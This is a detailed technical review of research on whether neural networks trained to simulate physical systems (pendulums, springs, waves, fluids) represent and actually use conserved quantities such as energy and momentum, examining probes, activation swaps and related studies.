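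Even an accurate probe with a sensible penalty may read along a different direction from the one the activations move in when the quantity changes. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe's direction a filter and the direction of movement a pattern. Suppose one unit carries E + N and another carries N, where E is energy and N is unrelated to it. Only the first unit changes with energy, but the probe recovers E by subtracting the second unit from the first. A swap along the probe's direction that is meant to raise E by ΔE therefore raises the first unit by ΔE/2 and lowers the second by ΔE/2. A later layer that reads only the first unit receives half of the intended change, and one that adds the two units receives none. The paper favours the pattern, estimated as the difference between average activations with and without a concept, when the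 aim is to specify the concept.

Swaps along one direction can also have misleadingly large effects. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) constructs a network in which one unit carries a quantity but isn't connected to the output, while another is connected but stays constant for all normal inputs. A swap along the sum of the two changes the second unit and therefore the output, making it look as if the network uses the first unit. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares such swaps with replacing all the activations at the same place, a comparison Liao and Cao don't report. It cites a language model in which swapping along a misleading direction reduced a measure of the correct answer by 46.7%, while replacing the whole layer's activations changed it by only 8%.

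### Networks trained separately on the wave equation

For the wave system, Liao and Cao trained one network to predict the next state of a vibrating string, described by 32 numbers, and another to output the string's energy. A linear probe for energy scored an R² of 0.13 on the next-state network and 0.99 on the network trained on energy. Training on energy changed the network itself and made energy much easier to decode, an effect that the readout heads can't show.

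The 0.99 is expected because that network had to output energy. The 0.13 is more informative, and Liao and Cao conclude from it that the next-state network never computes the sum of squares that makes up the energy, because predicting the next state doesn't require it.

This contradicts their main table, which lists the wave system, with a probe score of 0.99 and a next-state τ of 0.00, as a case of energy that a network represents without using. If they performed the swap in the next-state network, where the probe score was 0.13, then the probe's direction hardly tracked energy, and we would expect a τ of zero. If they performed it in the energy-trained network, the result doesn't concern a network trained to predict the next state. Either way, the wave system is evidence that energy is hard to decode from a next-state network, and it doesn't support the claim that such a network represents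 energy in decodable form but doesn't use it.

The string and the LC circuit both obey linear equations and have energies that are sums of squares, but the circuit's energy had a probe score of 0.99. If that score comes from a next-state network, the most obvious difference between the two systems is the number of inputs. Random nonlinear units can approximate energy easily from two inputs, but much less easily from 32.

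Liao and Cao don't report scores for an untrained network, which would show how much of each score arises without training. Their results therefore don't establish that training on next states produced the pendulum's perfect score.

Theory gives a rough idea of what an untrained network might score on a system like the wave. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, studied how well a weighted sum of random nonlinear units can fit a quadratic function of d independent, normally distributed inputs. Write the function as xᵀBx plus a constant. When the random weights favour no direction and the units far outnumber the inputs, but both numbers are large, the best achievable R² approaches

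Tr(B)² / (d · ‖B‖²)

where Tr(B) is the sum of the diagonal entries of B and ‖B‖² is the sum of its squared entries. For a difference of squares with equally many plus and minus signs, Tr(B) = 0 and the random units explain nothing. Energy is the favourable case, because all its squares count positively. If they have equal weight, the limit is 1.

With fewer units, the score is lower and depends on the nonlinear function. It is ρ/(1 + ρ) for units that square their input, where ρ is the number of units divided by the number of inputs. That gives 0.67 for 64 units and 32 inputs. For ReLU units, the general formula of Ghorbani and colleagues gives about 0.28 with 32 units and 0.52 with 64. The formula gives 0 for units whose response to −x is the negative of their response to x, such as tanh units without constant terms.

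These numbers are only a guide, since neighbouring points on a string move together and their squared values don't all count equally in the energy. Still, an untrained network might have scored anywhere from zero to well above 0.13. If it scored zero, next-state training made energy slightly easier to decode, and if it scored 0.5, training made energy harder to decode. The difference between 0.13 and 0.99 measures the effect of choosing one objective over the other, not the effect of next-state training on its own.

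Liao and Cao describe a grid of 32 points with a displacement and a velocity at each. That would make 64 inputs instead of 32, so even the number of inputs is somewhat uncertain.

### The two-unit bottleneck

The pendulum network with a two-unit layer was trained on the same objective as the wide one, but its energy score was about 0.003 instead of 1.00. The extra units must therefore have made energy linearly decodable, either through random features or as a by-product of the computation. Liao and Cao use the low score to argue that the probe hadn't missed energy in the wider networks.

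The result is weaker evidence than it may seem about which quantities next-state training favours. Accurate prediction requires both θ and ω, so a two-unit layer has to preserve both and has no room for a third independent coordinate. If one unit encoded energy, the network would have to recover the state from energy and one other number. A three-unit layer would be a better test because it could hold θ, ω and E separately. If energy were still unreadable after training from many random starts, that would be evidence that next-state training doesn't favour it even when there is space. The same layer in an untrained network would provide the baseline.

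### A network that others trained

Liao and Cao's largest test used Poseidon-B, a network with 158 million parameters that they hadn't trained. It belongs to a family of networks, introduced by Herde, Raonić and colleagues in *Poseidon* (2024), that learn to solve partial differential equations, the kind of equation that governs fluids. *PDE foundation models are skillful AI weather emulators for the Martian atmosphere* (2026) describes its input as a single snapshot of density, pressure and two components of velocity at each grid point. The network also receives the length of time to predict ahead.

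The quantity tested was the fluid's kinetic energy, the integral of ½(u² + v²) over the grid, where u and v are the two velocity components. Viscosity slowly drains this energy, so it is only approximately conserved. A linear probe at the network's narrowest point decoded the energy with an R² of 0.92. Swapping along the probe's direction gave a τ of +0.06 for the network's own prediction and +0.85 for a readout head trained on the same frozen activations. Closer to the output, on artificial velocity fields, the R² was 0.94 and the τ for the prediction was −0.04.

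This test has the same weaknesses as the smaller ones. The head was again new and the network unchanged, so the +0.85 is mostly further evidence that kinetic energy is decodable. Kinetic energy also stays the same when all velocities change sign, so changes in the prediction could cancel. Liao and Cao used 512 flows to study a layer with 768 features. If each flow contributed one snapshot, the probe had more weights than examples, which makes its direction depend heavily on the penalty. They report no results for an untrained Poseidon or for one trained on energy.

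The flows that Liao and Cao describe as real trajectories are simulations, unlike the artificial velocity fields they assembled for their other measurements on the network. The simulations come from the NS-Sines collection, one of the six on which Poseidon was pretrained, according to *Out-of-distribution transfer of PDE foundation models to material dynamics under extreme loading* (2026). Familiar inputs are reasonable for studying how a network normally operates. The result therefore extends the pattern to a larger network with a different architecture, but not to measured fluids or unfamiliar flows.

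*Physics Steering* (2025) added single directions to the activations of another physics foundation model, which changed how much the predicted flow rotated, how strongly it diffused and how fast it developed. Each direction was the difference in average activations between contrasting kinds of simulation, so in the terms above these directions are patterns rather than filters. They also describe visible features of the flow, which the network has to predict correctly, whereas total kinetic energy is a single sum over the whole grid. A useful follow-up would apply the same method to kinetic energy in Poseidon. If adding a difference of averages changed the energy of the predicted flow, the failure of the probe's direction to do so would be due to the probe.

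### Energy in a network that learns from video

No independent group appears to have repeated Liao and Cao's experiments. The closest test is in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (Bao, 2026), which includes the untrained control that Liao and Cao's experiments lack. Bao trained DreamerV3, a network that learns to predict future observations, on video of a frictionless pendulum. This task differs from predicting the next state from the full current state, because a single frame doesn't show velocity and the network has to infer it from the sequence.

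Bao searched for energy without specifying what energy is. He reduced the activations to 12 dimensions, formed all polynomials in them up to degree 4, and looked for one that barely changes within a trajectory but differs between trajectories. To do this, he minimised the average variance within a trajectory divided by the total variance. To help choose among the best candidates, he also used a criterion based on how the network's own predictions move through the activations. In three trained networks, the chosen quantity had correlations of 0.967 to 0.975 with the true energy. In six untrained networks, the correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.91, and four exceeded 0.7.

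A pendulum has essentially only one independent quantity that stays constant within a swing and differs between swings. Any activations that retain angle and velocity can therefore yield something like energy, whether or not the network was trained. Bao's polynomials are more flexible than a linear probe, so we can't use his scores for untrained networks to predict what Liao and Cao would have found. But given those scores, we also can't safely assume that an untrained pendulum network would score low. In Bao's experiment, training mainly made the result consistent from one network to the next.

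Bao then tested whether the quantity matters when the network predicts many steps ahead without seeing new frames. The quantity had stayed nearly constant while the network received real video, but now it drifted. At every step, he moved the activations along the direction in which the quantity changes fastest, to bring it back towards its starting value. Over 50 steps, the strongest correction he tried reduced the error in the predicted video by 2.9%, 3.3% and 3.5% in the three networks. Applying the same correction to random polynomials usually made predictions worse, with a median increase in error of 54%.

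The benefit is small and not fully specific to energy. In one of the three networks, 3 of 20 random polynomials did better than energy over the range of correction strengths, and the best of them reduced the error by 21.9%. Bao also used the same 52 trajectories to find the conserved quantity and to measure the improvement.

His result is consistent with Liao and Cao's. The correction follows a curved function of the activations and so changes whatever encodes angle and velocity, whereas Liao and Cao tried to change only energy, by moving the activations along one fixed direction. The correction would be expected to improve predictions even if the network represented only the state and its errors gradually gave that state the wrong energy. The two tests also cover very different lengths of time. In Liao and Cao's simulations, gravity changes the pendulum's velocity by at most 0.2 in one step,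 so a network that copied its input would be nearly right, and an error in energy would have little chance to accumulate.

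## When does a decodable quantity affect the prediction, and does that matter?

In Liao and Cao's experiments, swapping energy along the probe's direction left the next-state prediction uncorrelated with energy. Swapping linear momentum changed the prediction strongly, although momentum is also conserved. They attribute the difference to how each quantity relates to the network's outputs. They call a quantity output-entangled if it is roughly a weighted sum of the outputs plus a constant, in which case editing it changes the prediction for algebraic reasons alone. They call it output-separated if it depends on the outputs nonlinearly and has no linear part over the data in question, and they expect editing it to have no effect on the prediction.

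### Momentum of two bodies

Take two bodies of unit mass joined by a spring, with velocities v₁ and v₂ and momentum P = v₁ + v₂. Suppose the hidden layer holds the two velocities, h = (v₁, v₂), and the positions reach the output by another route. A linear probe for P then has weights (1, 1), so its direction is û = (1, 1)/√2. Swapping in the value from a donor state with momentum P′ gives

h_new = (v₁, v₂) + û (P′ − P)/√2 = (v₁ + ΔP/2, v₂ + ΔP/2)

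where ΔP = P′ − P. With velocities of 1 and 3 and a donor momentum of 10, for example, the swap turns them into 4 and 6. The rest of the network only has to add the spring's pull over one time step. That pull depends on the positions and acts on the two bodies in opposite directions, so it cancels in the sum. The predicted momentum therefore shifts by exactly ΔP, and τ, the correlation between the change in output and the change in the quantity, is 1.

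This network never adds the two velocities together. A swap along v₁ − v₂, or along any other mixture of the two, would change the prediction just as regularly. The τ of 1 shows that the network uses the velocities, but not that momentum plays a separate role.

The result also holds for less tidy layers. If the output computes the velocities as r₁·h and r₂·h, then r₁ + r₂ is a perfect probe for P, and a swap along it again changes the predicted momentum by ΔP. Larger layers usually allow other perfect probes, whose directions may overlap less with those the output uses. This overlap also matters in language models. *Decodability is Not Causality* tested a truthfulness probe and reports that removing features that both the probe and the answer depended on flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random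 features flipped 1%.

### Why energy has no such direction

The kinetic energy of the two bodies is ½(v₁² + v₂²). If each body moves left as often as right, at the same speeds, then energy is uncorrelated with both velocities, by the same symmetry as in the pendulum's two-unit layer. The layer (v₁, v₂) therefore has no energy direction to swap along. Energy may still be decodable from a larger layer through by-products that don't affect the output, such as |ω| in the example with two ReLU units.

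This half of the rule predicts only that τ will be near zero, not that the swap has no effect. As with pendulums swinging left and right, opposite changes can cancel in the correlation even if a network computes its prediction from energy.

Whether a quantity has a linear part also depends on the data. If every body moves right, energy can be close to output-entangled, like the squared speed of a wheel that always spins in the same direction. Under the rule, swapping the energy should then change the prediction. Liao and Cao's definition allows for this because it refers to the distribution of the data, but they report no experiment that changes only the distribution. Such an experiment would be easy to run, and its outcome for a real network isn't obvious.

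### The momentum results have the wrong sign

Liao and Cao tested linear momentum in a two-body spring system and in their wave system. Probes decoded momentum with an R² of 0.98 and 0.99, and the reported next-state τ values were −1.02 and −0.71. For the spring's energy, which is quadratic in the outputs, τ was −0.05. They describe these results as a spectrum from strong to weak to no entanglement.

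The sizes fit the rule, but the derivation predicts positive values. The value −1.02 is outside the possible range for a correlation, and the paper gives it elsewhere as −0.69. The −1.02 may be the regression slope, which the researchers also computed, since the derivation gives a slope of size 1 for the total momentum. That would not explain the negative sign.

Liao and Cao mention that the effect can be negative but don't work out how. This can happen if they measured a single predicted velocity. Suppose the hidden layer is (v₁, 2v₁ + v₂). A probe then finds P by subtracting the first activation from the second, so a swap that changes P by ΔP lowers the first by ΔP/2 and raises the second by ΔP/2. The predicted v₁ falls by ΔP/2, and the predicted v₂, which is the second activation minus twice the first, rises by 3ΔP/2. Because the two changes must add up to ΔP, the larger one always has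 the same sign as ΔP. A negative τ would therefore mean that they measured the velocity that changed less, consistently enough to make the average over five random starts negative. The analysis could also have a reversed sign, but the error would have to affect the momentum runs and not the readout heads, whose values are positive.

### Changing the output to asinh(P)

In what they call the paper's cleanest control, Liao and Cao kept the spring system and the activations fixed and trained a new head to output asinh(P). This function is close to P for small values and grows only logarithmically for large ones. Averaged over three random starts, τ rose from −1.02 to +0.60. They argue that the output's algebra must have caused the rise because nothing else had changed.

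But the target changed too, from the next positions and velocities to a single number, asinh(P). An accurate head for that number has to track P, just as the pendulum head had to track energy. Because asinh(P) always increases with P, we should expect a positive τ. The paper's main table also lists a τ of +1.00 for a head trained on an objective that rewards momentum. If that head outputs P itself, as the paper's description of the heads implies, its output is linear in momentum, and the sign changed without any nonlinearity.

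The nonlinearity doesn't fully explain the lower value of +0.60 either. If momentum is normally distributed, a head that followed every swap exactly would have a τ of at least 0.80, however strongly asinh compresses large values. Redundant copies of momentum, or a head that reads it from other combinations of activations, could explain the remaining gap.

A better test would change the form of the output but keep its information. For a mass on a spring, position and velocity determine the energy and the phase (how far through its cycle the mass is), and vice versa. A head that outputs the next energy and phase therefore needs exactly the same information as one that outputs the next position and velocity. The rule predicts that an energy swap will change the output of the energy-and-phase head and leave the output of the position-and-velocity head uncorrelated with energy.

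### Poseidon at two depths

Liao and Cao also tested the rule in Poseidon-B, the large fluid network that others had trained. They compared kinetic energy with ∫u, the horizontal velocity summed over the whole grid, which is the fluid's counterpart of P. Using artificial velocity fields, they made the swaps at the network's narrowest point, the bottleneck, and again in a layer close to the output:

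| Layer | Quantity | Probe R² | Slope | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Kinetic energy | 0.850 | +0.0032 | +0.06 |
| Bottleneck | ∫u | 0.998 | −0.0007 | +0.06 |
| Near the output | Kinetic energy | 0.936 | +0.0002 | −0.04 |
| Near the output | ∫u | 1.000 | +0.1582 | +0.36 |

Near the output, the results fit the rule, and the sign is positive, as the derivation predicts. Liao and Cao stress that the slope for ∫u is about 800 times the slope for kinetic energy, but the two slopes have different units, so comparing the τ values is safer. A random direction also had a positive slope in the layer near the output, at +0.022, about a seventh of the slope for ∫u.

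The bottleneck result contradicts the rule as Liao and Cao define it. Their definition depends only on the quantity and the outputs, so ∫u is output-entangled no matter where in the network it is edited. They respond that the whole nonlinear decoder lies between the bottleneck and the output and breaks the linear relation, and that swapping ∫u did change the prediction in a much shallower network. This explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the result, and it doesn't specify how far from the output the rule stops working. The numbers also need checking, because a slope and a correlation computed from the same swaps must have the same sign, and for ∫u at the bottleneck they don't.

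Another possible explanation is that the average horizontal velocity bypasses the bottleneck. Poseidon is a U-Net, so additional connections carry early activations directly to later layers. If the velocity reaches the output along those connections, a swap at the bottleneck might do little even if the decoder were linear. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) describes a comparable failure in language models that infer a task from examples in the prompt. A probe identified the task with 100% accuracy, but replacing the activations at any one position never transferred it. Transfer required replacing the activations at nearly all positions together. Replacing all the bottleneck activations with a donor's would help test this explanation for Poseidon. If the predicted ∫u still didn't follow the donor's, the information must be reaching the output another way.

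### Twelve networks and a shortcut

The practical case for measuring τ rests on a separate experiment by Liao and Cao. They studied twelve networks trained on a task with a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the target in the training data but not elsewhere. Although a probe decoded the quantity that determines the target with an R² of 1.00 in all twelve, six networks had an accuracy of 0.14 on unfamiliar data and the other six had an accuracy of 1.00. The "deployment gap", a difference between two τ values, was about −0.13 in the low-accuracy networks and +0.66 in the high-accuracy ones. Across all twelve, its correlation with accuracy was +0.97.

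With two tight clusters, such a correlation is easy to obtain. If all six networks in each group were identical, any measure that differed between the groups would correlate with accuracy at exactly 1 or −1. Now let the gap vary randomly within each group, with a standard deviation of 0.10, while accuracy stays fixed. The correlation becomes

r = (0.79/2) / √((0.79/2)² + 0.10²) = 0.97

where 0.79 is the distance between the group means. This is the reported value, in a case where the gap says nothing about which network in a group will do better. How each network was trained, coded as 0 or 1, might predict accuracy just as well.

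The separation is unlikely to be due to chance, since a meaningless score would rank all six networks in a specified group above all six in the other only once in 924 times. The experiment therefore supports the modest claim that the gap can distinguish two very different kinds of network when a probe's R² cannot. It doesn't show that networks with a somewhat larger gap generalise somewhat better.

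It is also unclear what the gap measures in this experiment. Liao and Cao define it as the τ of a readout head minus the τ of the network's own output, so a network that uses the quantity in its output should have a small gap. They advise other researchers to treat a large gap as a sign that a network represents a quantity without using it. Yet here they describe the networks with the large gap as the ones that use the quantity. The numbers would make sense if the gap were the response to the true quantity minus the response to the shortcut, but Liao and Cao don't define it that way. They also say little about the task, which makes the result hard to check, even though they offer it as their main evidence that the contrast between the two τ values isn't circular.

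### Do causal measures predict behaviour on unfamiliar data?

Language models provide better evidence that they can. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which questions Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. They first located activations that carry an intermediate result, such as whether a price is above a lower bound. For each new question, they copied those activations into runs on questions the model had answered correctly, and measured how often the resulting answer matched the one the intermediate result implied. They compared this method with using the model's confidence and with probes trained to separate right from wrong answers.

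Each method's score was the chance that it ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. On questions about whether a price lies between two bounds, a probe on the prompt's last token scored 0.955 and the causal method scored 0.907. When the currency format changed, the probe's score fell to 0.627, while the causal method's fell only to 0.856. Over ten such changes across five tasks, the causal method scored best in eight, and its average score was 13.84% higher than earlier methods' average.

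However, some representations in earlier layers had large effects on the answer but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the causal method predicted correctness no better than the model's confidence did when the format was familiar. Huang and colleagues predicted whether one model's individual answers were correct, whereas Liao and Cao wanted to know which of several networks would generalise.

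Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) compared whole networks in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, and their results complicate the case for causal measures. They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses. Two rules gave the same answers on the training data. One accepts any string with equally many opening and closing parentheses, and the other also requires the parentheses to be properly nested. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On strings such as ")(", where the rules disagree, some networks followed the counting rule and others mostly followed the nesting rule.

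Using only familiar strings, Li and colleagues looked for attention heads (the separate attention operations within a layer) that distinguished the places where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. But replacing the attention patterns with uniform ones made networks with one type of head less likely to follow the rule and networks with the other type more likely to follow it. The second type had therefore been making networks less likely to follow the rule, even though its presence predicted that they would. In a second set of 79 networks, which turned English statements into questions, removing the predictive heads changed almost nothing.

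An edit's effect on familiar data also poorly predicted its effect on new data. Making attention uniform reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and across networks this effect had a correlation of 0.24 with the effect on new strings. Li and colleagues suspect that networks contain backup mechanisms that compensate on familiar inputs but fail on others. If so, a network could have a τ near zero on ordinary pendulum swings and still rely on energy for unusual ones.

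They also tested their predictions on combinations of depth and weight decay that they had left out of the fit, a check the twelve-network experiment lacks. Their networks cluster by rule too, and depth, number of heads and weight decay alone predicted which networks followed the nesting rule with a score of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for predictions from the attention heads. On the left-out combinations, the training settings scored 0.54, barely above guessing, while the attention heads still scored 0.73. Holding out every network trained in a particular way would show whether the gap Liao and Cao found reflects more than which group a network belongs to.

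A fair comparison would also give probes a harder test than an R² on familiar data. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) proposes checking whether the probe still works out of distribution. In the twelve networks, a probe fitted on ordinary data and tested on shifted data might have separated the two groups without any swaps. But success on new data wouldn't prove that a network uses the quantity. Emneby and colleagues tested their unpenalised probe on new sequences from the same source, and its squared error was less than a tenth of the penalised probe's, yet edits along its direction had no effect.

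For networks that simulate physics, prediction over many steps is the more relevant test. Liao and Cao used a single step so that accumulated errors wouldn't obscure the direct effect of the swap. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) applies a stricter test, in which one edit must produce the intended trajectory while the network runs without further input. In the two-body example, a momentum swap would pass, since an accurate network would preserve the added ΔP at every later step. An energy swap would pass only if the predicted motion reached the donor's energy and stayed there.

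## Does predicting the full state remove the pressure to represent conserved quantities?

Liao and Cao also have a theoretical explanation for why their next-state networks did not appear to use energy. The network receives the full state, which already determines the next one, so the energy adds no information. They call next-state prediction the worst-case objective for finding a conserved quantity that a network uses. If the explanation is right, this objective puts no pressure on a network of any size or architecture to compute a pendulum's energy.

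### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument runs:

1. The full state is a sufficient statistic for the next state: given θ and ω, no further fact about the pendulum improves the prediction.
2. Energy is a function of the state.
3. Energy therefore adds no information about the next state to a network that receives the full state.
4. Training rewards only what lowers the prediction error.
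5. So nothing in training pushes the network to represent energy.

Steps 1 to 3 hold for any noiseless simulation in which the network sees every state variable. In the notation of information theory, step 3 is

I(s′; E | s) = 0

where s is the current state and s′ the next. The left side measures how much the energy would reduce the uncertainty about s′ for someone who already knows s. Step 4 is roughly right. Weight decay also rewards small weights, but that gives a network no reason to add energy.

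Step 5 doesn't follow, because the equation holds for every function of the state. All activations in a feedforward network are functions of its input, so none of them adds information beyond what the input contains. If redundancy removed the pressure to represent a quantity, training would put no pressure on the network to compute anything in its hidden layers.

### Redundant quantities that a network has to compute

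The force on the pendulum is a simple example. With g = 9.81, the velocity after a step of 0.02 s is approximately ω − 0.196 sin θ. The sine adds no information beyond θ, but a network that replaced sin θ with the best multiple of θ would have a typical error of about 0.017 in the next velocity, for angles spread evenly between −90° and 90°. Gradient descent can remove this error only by making the network's response to θ close to a sine. The network therefore has to compute sin θ in some form, though it need not store it along a direction of its own, since several hidden units can each supply part of the curve.

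The argument also fails when energy is the target. The network then has to output energy, but the state still determines it, so energy remains redundant given the input. This contradicts Liao and Cao, who write that an objective which rewards energy removes the redundancy.

A better criterion is whether a cheap computation of the target passes through the quantity, where "cheap" means feasible with the network's layers and units and without large weights. For short steps, energy fails this test. Expanding the next velocity in powers of the step length Δt gives

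ω′ = ω − (g sin θ)Δt − (gω cos θ)Δt²/2 + g sin θ (ω² + g cos θ)Δt³/6 + …

Energy could first be useful in the last term shown, because ω² + g cos θ equals 2E + 3g cos θ. For swings of up to 90° and a step of 0.02 s, that term stays below 0.0002, about a thousandth of the largest contribution from g sin θ. The network could also compute the term directly from ω² and cos θ, without using energy. It could instead compute the next velocity from the energy and the next angle θ′, as ±√(2(E + g cos θ′)), but it would need to compute both, take a square root and choose the correct sign.

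So Liao and Cao's conclusion is plausible for their short steps, but not because of sufficiency, the reason they give, which holds regardless of step length. Step length matters because it affects how much computation the prediction takes.

Nobody has a general way to measure which of two computations is easier for a network, so one could explain almost any result afterwards by saying that the network learned the easier one. The criterion makes testable predictions only where a change in the task is known to make one of the computations easier or harder.

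### How a longer step changes the computation

One such change is to predict further ahead. A pendulum's period depends on its energy. For unit mass and a length of 1 m, the period is

T = (4/√g) · K(k), with k² = (1 + E/g)/2

where K is the complete elliptic integral of the first kind, a standard function that increases with k. A wide swing therefore takes longer than a narrow one:

| | Swing of 10° | Swing of 90° | Difference |
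|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | −9.66 | 0 | 9.66 |
| Period | 2.01 s | 2.37 s | 0.36 s |
| Cycles in 0.02 s | 0.0100 | 0.0084 | 0.0015 |
| Cycles in 20 s | 9.95 | 8.45 | 1.50 |

Over 0.02 s the difference is tiny, and the term in sin θ already accounts for nearly all of it. Over 20 s the two pendulums end up one and a half cycles apart. To predict the position to within a hundredth of a cycle, a network would need the energy to within roughly 0.7% of the energy difference between the two swings, or an equivalent quantity such as the amplitude or period.

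A network with only a few layers can't carry out 1,000 short steps one after another. A much shorter computation is available:

1. Compute the energy and the phase from θ and ω.
2. Compute the period from the energy.
3. Advance the phase by 20 s divided by the period.
4. Convert the energy and the new phase back into an angle and a velocity.

This route involves computing energy or an equivalent quantity. A linear probe for energy would probably score well even if the network computed frequency instead, because frequency is nearly a linear function of energy over this range. At an amplitude of 60°, frequency differs from a straight line between the two swings in the table by only about 5% of the total change.

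Lusch, Kutz and Brunton (2017), in *Deep learning for universal linear embeddings of nonlinear dynamics*, built a network that works almost this way. An encoder converts the pendulum's angle and velocity into a point in a plane, and each time step rotates that point about the origin. A second, small network sets the speed of rotation from the point's distance to the origin. A decoder then converts the rotated point back into an angle and velocity. Rotation leaves the distance unchanged, so if the predictions are accurate, the distance must be a function of energy. The network was trained on predictions over several steps, and it learned to reproduce the drop in the pendulum's frequency as its energy increases.

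Lusch and colleagues argue that without the auxiliary network, a model of this kind needs many more dimensions, because it has to approximate the changing frequency with a long series of harmonics. This suggests that using energy reduces the number of dimensions a model needs. It doesn't show that an ordinary network would learn to use energy this way, since they designed the dependence into the architecture.

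Other network designs may not need to represent energy. *KoopGen* (2026) describes energy-dependent frequencies as a challenge for most neural methods. Its own network blends two learned rotations, and their weights change during each pendulum swing. One rotation dominates near the turning points, and the other becomes active near the lowest point. Energy is constant during a swing, so the weights can't be a function of energy alone.

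### Experiments with longer horizons

No published experiment appears to vary the step length for a physical system and then probe the network for energy. A mass on a spring would be a good control because its period, unlike a pendulum's, is the same at every energy. In suitable units, its position after any time t is q cos t + v sin t, a weighted sum of its current position q and velocity v. Longer steps should therefore make computing energy useful for predicting a pendulum but not a spring. The same applies to Liao and Cao's LC circuit and wave equation, which are also linear.

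A very long step could also make the target too hard for the network to learn. After 200 s, the swings of 10° and 90° are 15 cycles apart, so small differences in the initial state produce large differences in the target. If the network can't learn the target, a low probe score for energy would be weak evidence about the objective.

The closest experiments are in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (Ratzon and Barak, 2025). In their simplest task, a network receives a position on a line and a move in either direction, up to a maximum length, and predicts the resulting position. Each position has an arbitrary code, so the codes of neighbouring positions are no more alike than those of distant ones. With short moves, the last hidden layer showed no clear order. With moves of up to half the line, its activations in deep networks collapsed onto a curve that followed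 the order of the positions. The maximum move length needed for this order to appear grew in proportion to the length of the line.

Ratzon and Barak found similar effects in nonlinear networks. In one task, a network received an image of a handwritten digit and a number to add, and had to generate an image of the sum. Training with larger additions made the sum easier to decode linearly and improved accuracy on combinations absent from training. But a longer horizon did not always help. In one type of network, the activations became most compact when the largest move was about half the line, and spread out again with larger moves.

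These results show that the horizon can change how a network represents the same underlying variable, but they don't settle the question about energy. The variable in these tasks is the position or digit that the network has to output, whereas energy would be an intermediate quantity. Lengthening the horizon in these tasks also adds kinds of moves and training examples, while a pendulum experiment could change only Δt.

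Training on rollouts, in which a network repeatedly receives its own short-step prediction as input, differs from training it to predict one long step. The network can still predict each short step without computing energy, but even small energy errors now increase the training error because they change the pendulum's period. An energy error of 0.1 shifts the pendulum by about 0.016 of a cycle after 20 s and twice that after 40 s. Rollout training should therefore make the predicted energy more accurate, which a network can achieve by predicting the angle and velocity more accurately.

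### Networks that have to compute motion from energy

Another way to test the argument is to keep the target and change how the network has to compute it. *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2019) introduced a design whose only direct output is a single number Ĥ for each state. The predicted motion follows from the slopes of Ĥ:

q̇ = ∂Ĥ/∂p and ṗ = −∂Ĥ/∂q

Here q is position and p is momentum, which for a pendulum of unit mass and length are θ and ω. If Ĥ is the energy, these equations reduce to the pendulum's equations of motion. Training compares only the predicted rates of change with the true ones.

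This network satisfies every premise of the sufficiency argument. It receives the full state, which determines the target, and its training uses no energy values. An accurate network must still compute something close to the energy, up to an additive constant, because its architecture cannot produce the correct motion any other way.

The 2019 experiments also show that the usual training error, which measures error on rates of change, can be almost the same for two networks that differ greatly in how well they conserve energy. For a mass on a spring, the Hamiltonian network and a plain network had test errors of 0.036 and 0.037, but their energy errors, by the paper's measure, were 0.00038 and 0.170. For a pendulum, the energy errors were much closer, at 0.025 and 0.042.

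Hamiltonian networks often predict long trajectories better than plain ones, and many researchers attributed this advantage to energy conservation. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tested that explanation on simulated chains of pendulums and springs in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*. In both kinds of network, the energy error closely tracked the error in the predicted trajectory. At the same trajectory error, the Hamiltonian networks conserved the true energy no better than the plain ones.

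Most of the Hamiltonian networks' advantage came from what Gruver and colleagues call second-order structure, in which the network learns only the acceleration and the change in position follows from the velocity. Many Hamiltonian networks have this structure because they treat kinetic and potential energy separately. Plain networks with this structure added matched the Hamiltonian ones on many systems.

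The exceptions support the idea that the amount of computation matters. The Hamiltonian networks kept an advantage on chains of pendulums described by angles, where the formula for the accelerations has many more terms than the formula for the energy. The advantage disappeared on spring pendulums in ordinary coordinates, where the two formulas are about equally complex. Learning the motion through energy thus seems to help when energy is the simpler function. However, Gruver and colleagues measured prediction error and did not probe the plain networks for energy.

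They also derived a limit on how fast a network's predictions can gain or lose energy. If its predicted rates of change are off by at most δ, then after a time T

energy error ≤ T · δ · (steepest slope of the energy)

For the 1 m pendulum with swings of up to 90°, the steepest slope of the energy is about 9.9. With δ = 0.001, the energy drifts by at most 0.2 in 20 s, or 2% of the energy difference between 10° and 90° swings. A network can therefore nearly conserve energy just by predicting the motion accurately, so steady energy in its predictions is not evidence that it represents energy.

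Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe's (2026) results in *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics* partly conflict with those of Gruver and colleagues. They trained a Hamiltonian network and a plain network of nearly equal size on the same pendulum data, and used the same numerical method to turn the predicted rates of change into trajectories. Both networks fitted the rates closely. Over about 16 periods, the plain network's energy drifted 42 times as far on average as the Hamiltonian network's. The Hamiltonian network's drift had stopped growing within the first period.

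The conflict is clearest after about one and a half periods, when the two networks had similar average squared trajectory errors, at 2.8 and 2.3 millionths. Gruver and colleagues' reasoning implies that the energy errors should have been similar too, but the Hamiltonian network's average energy drift was less than a quarter of the plain network's. The exact ratio is uncertain because the plain network's results varied widely between random starts. Second-order structure can't explain the difference, because Kemunto and colleagues let their Hamiltonian network learn any function of position and momentum.

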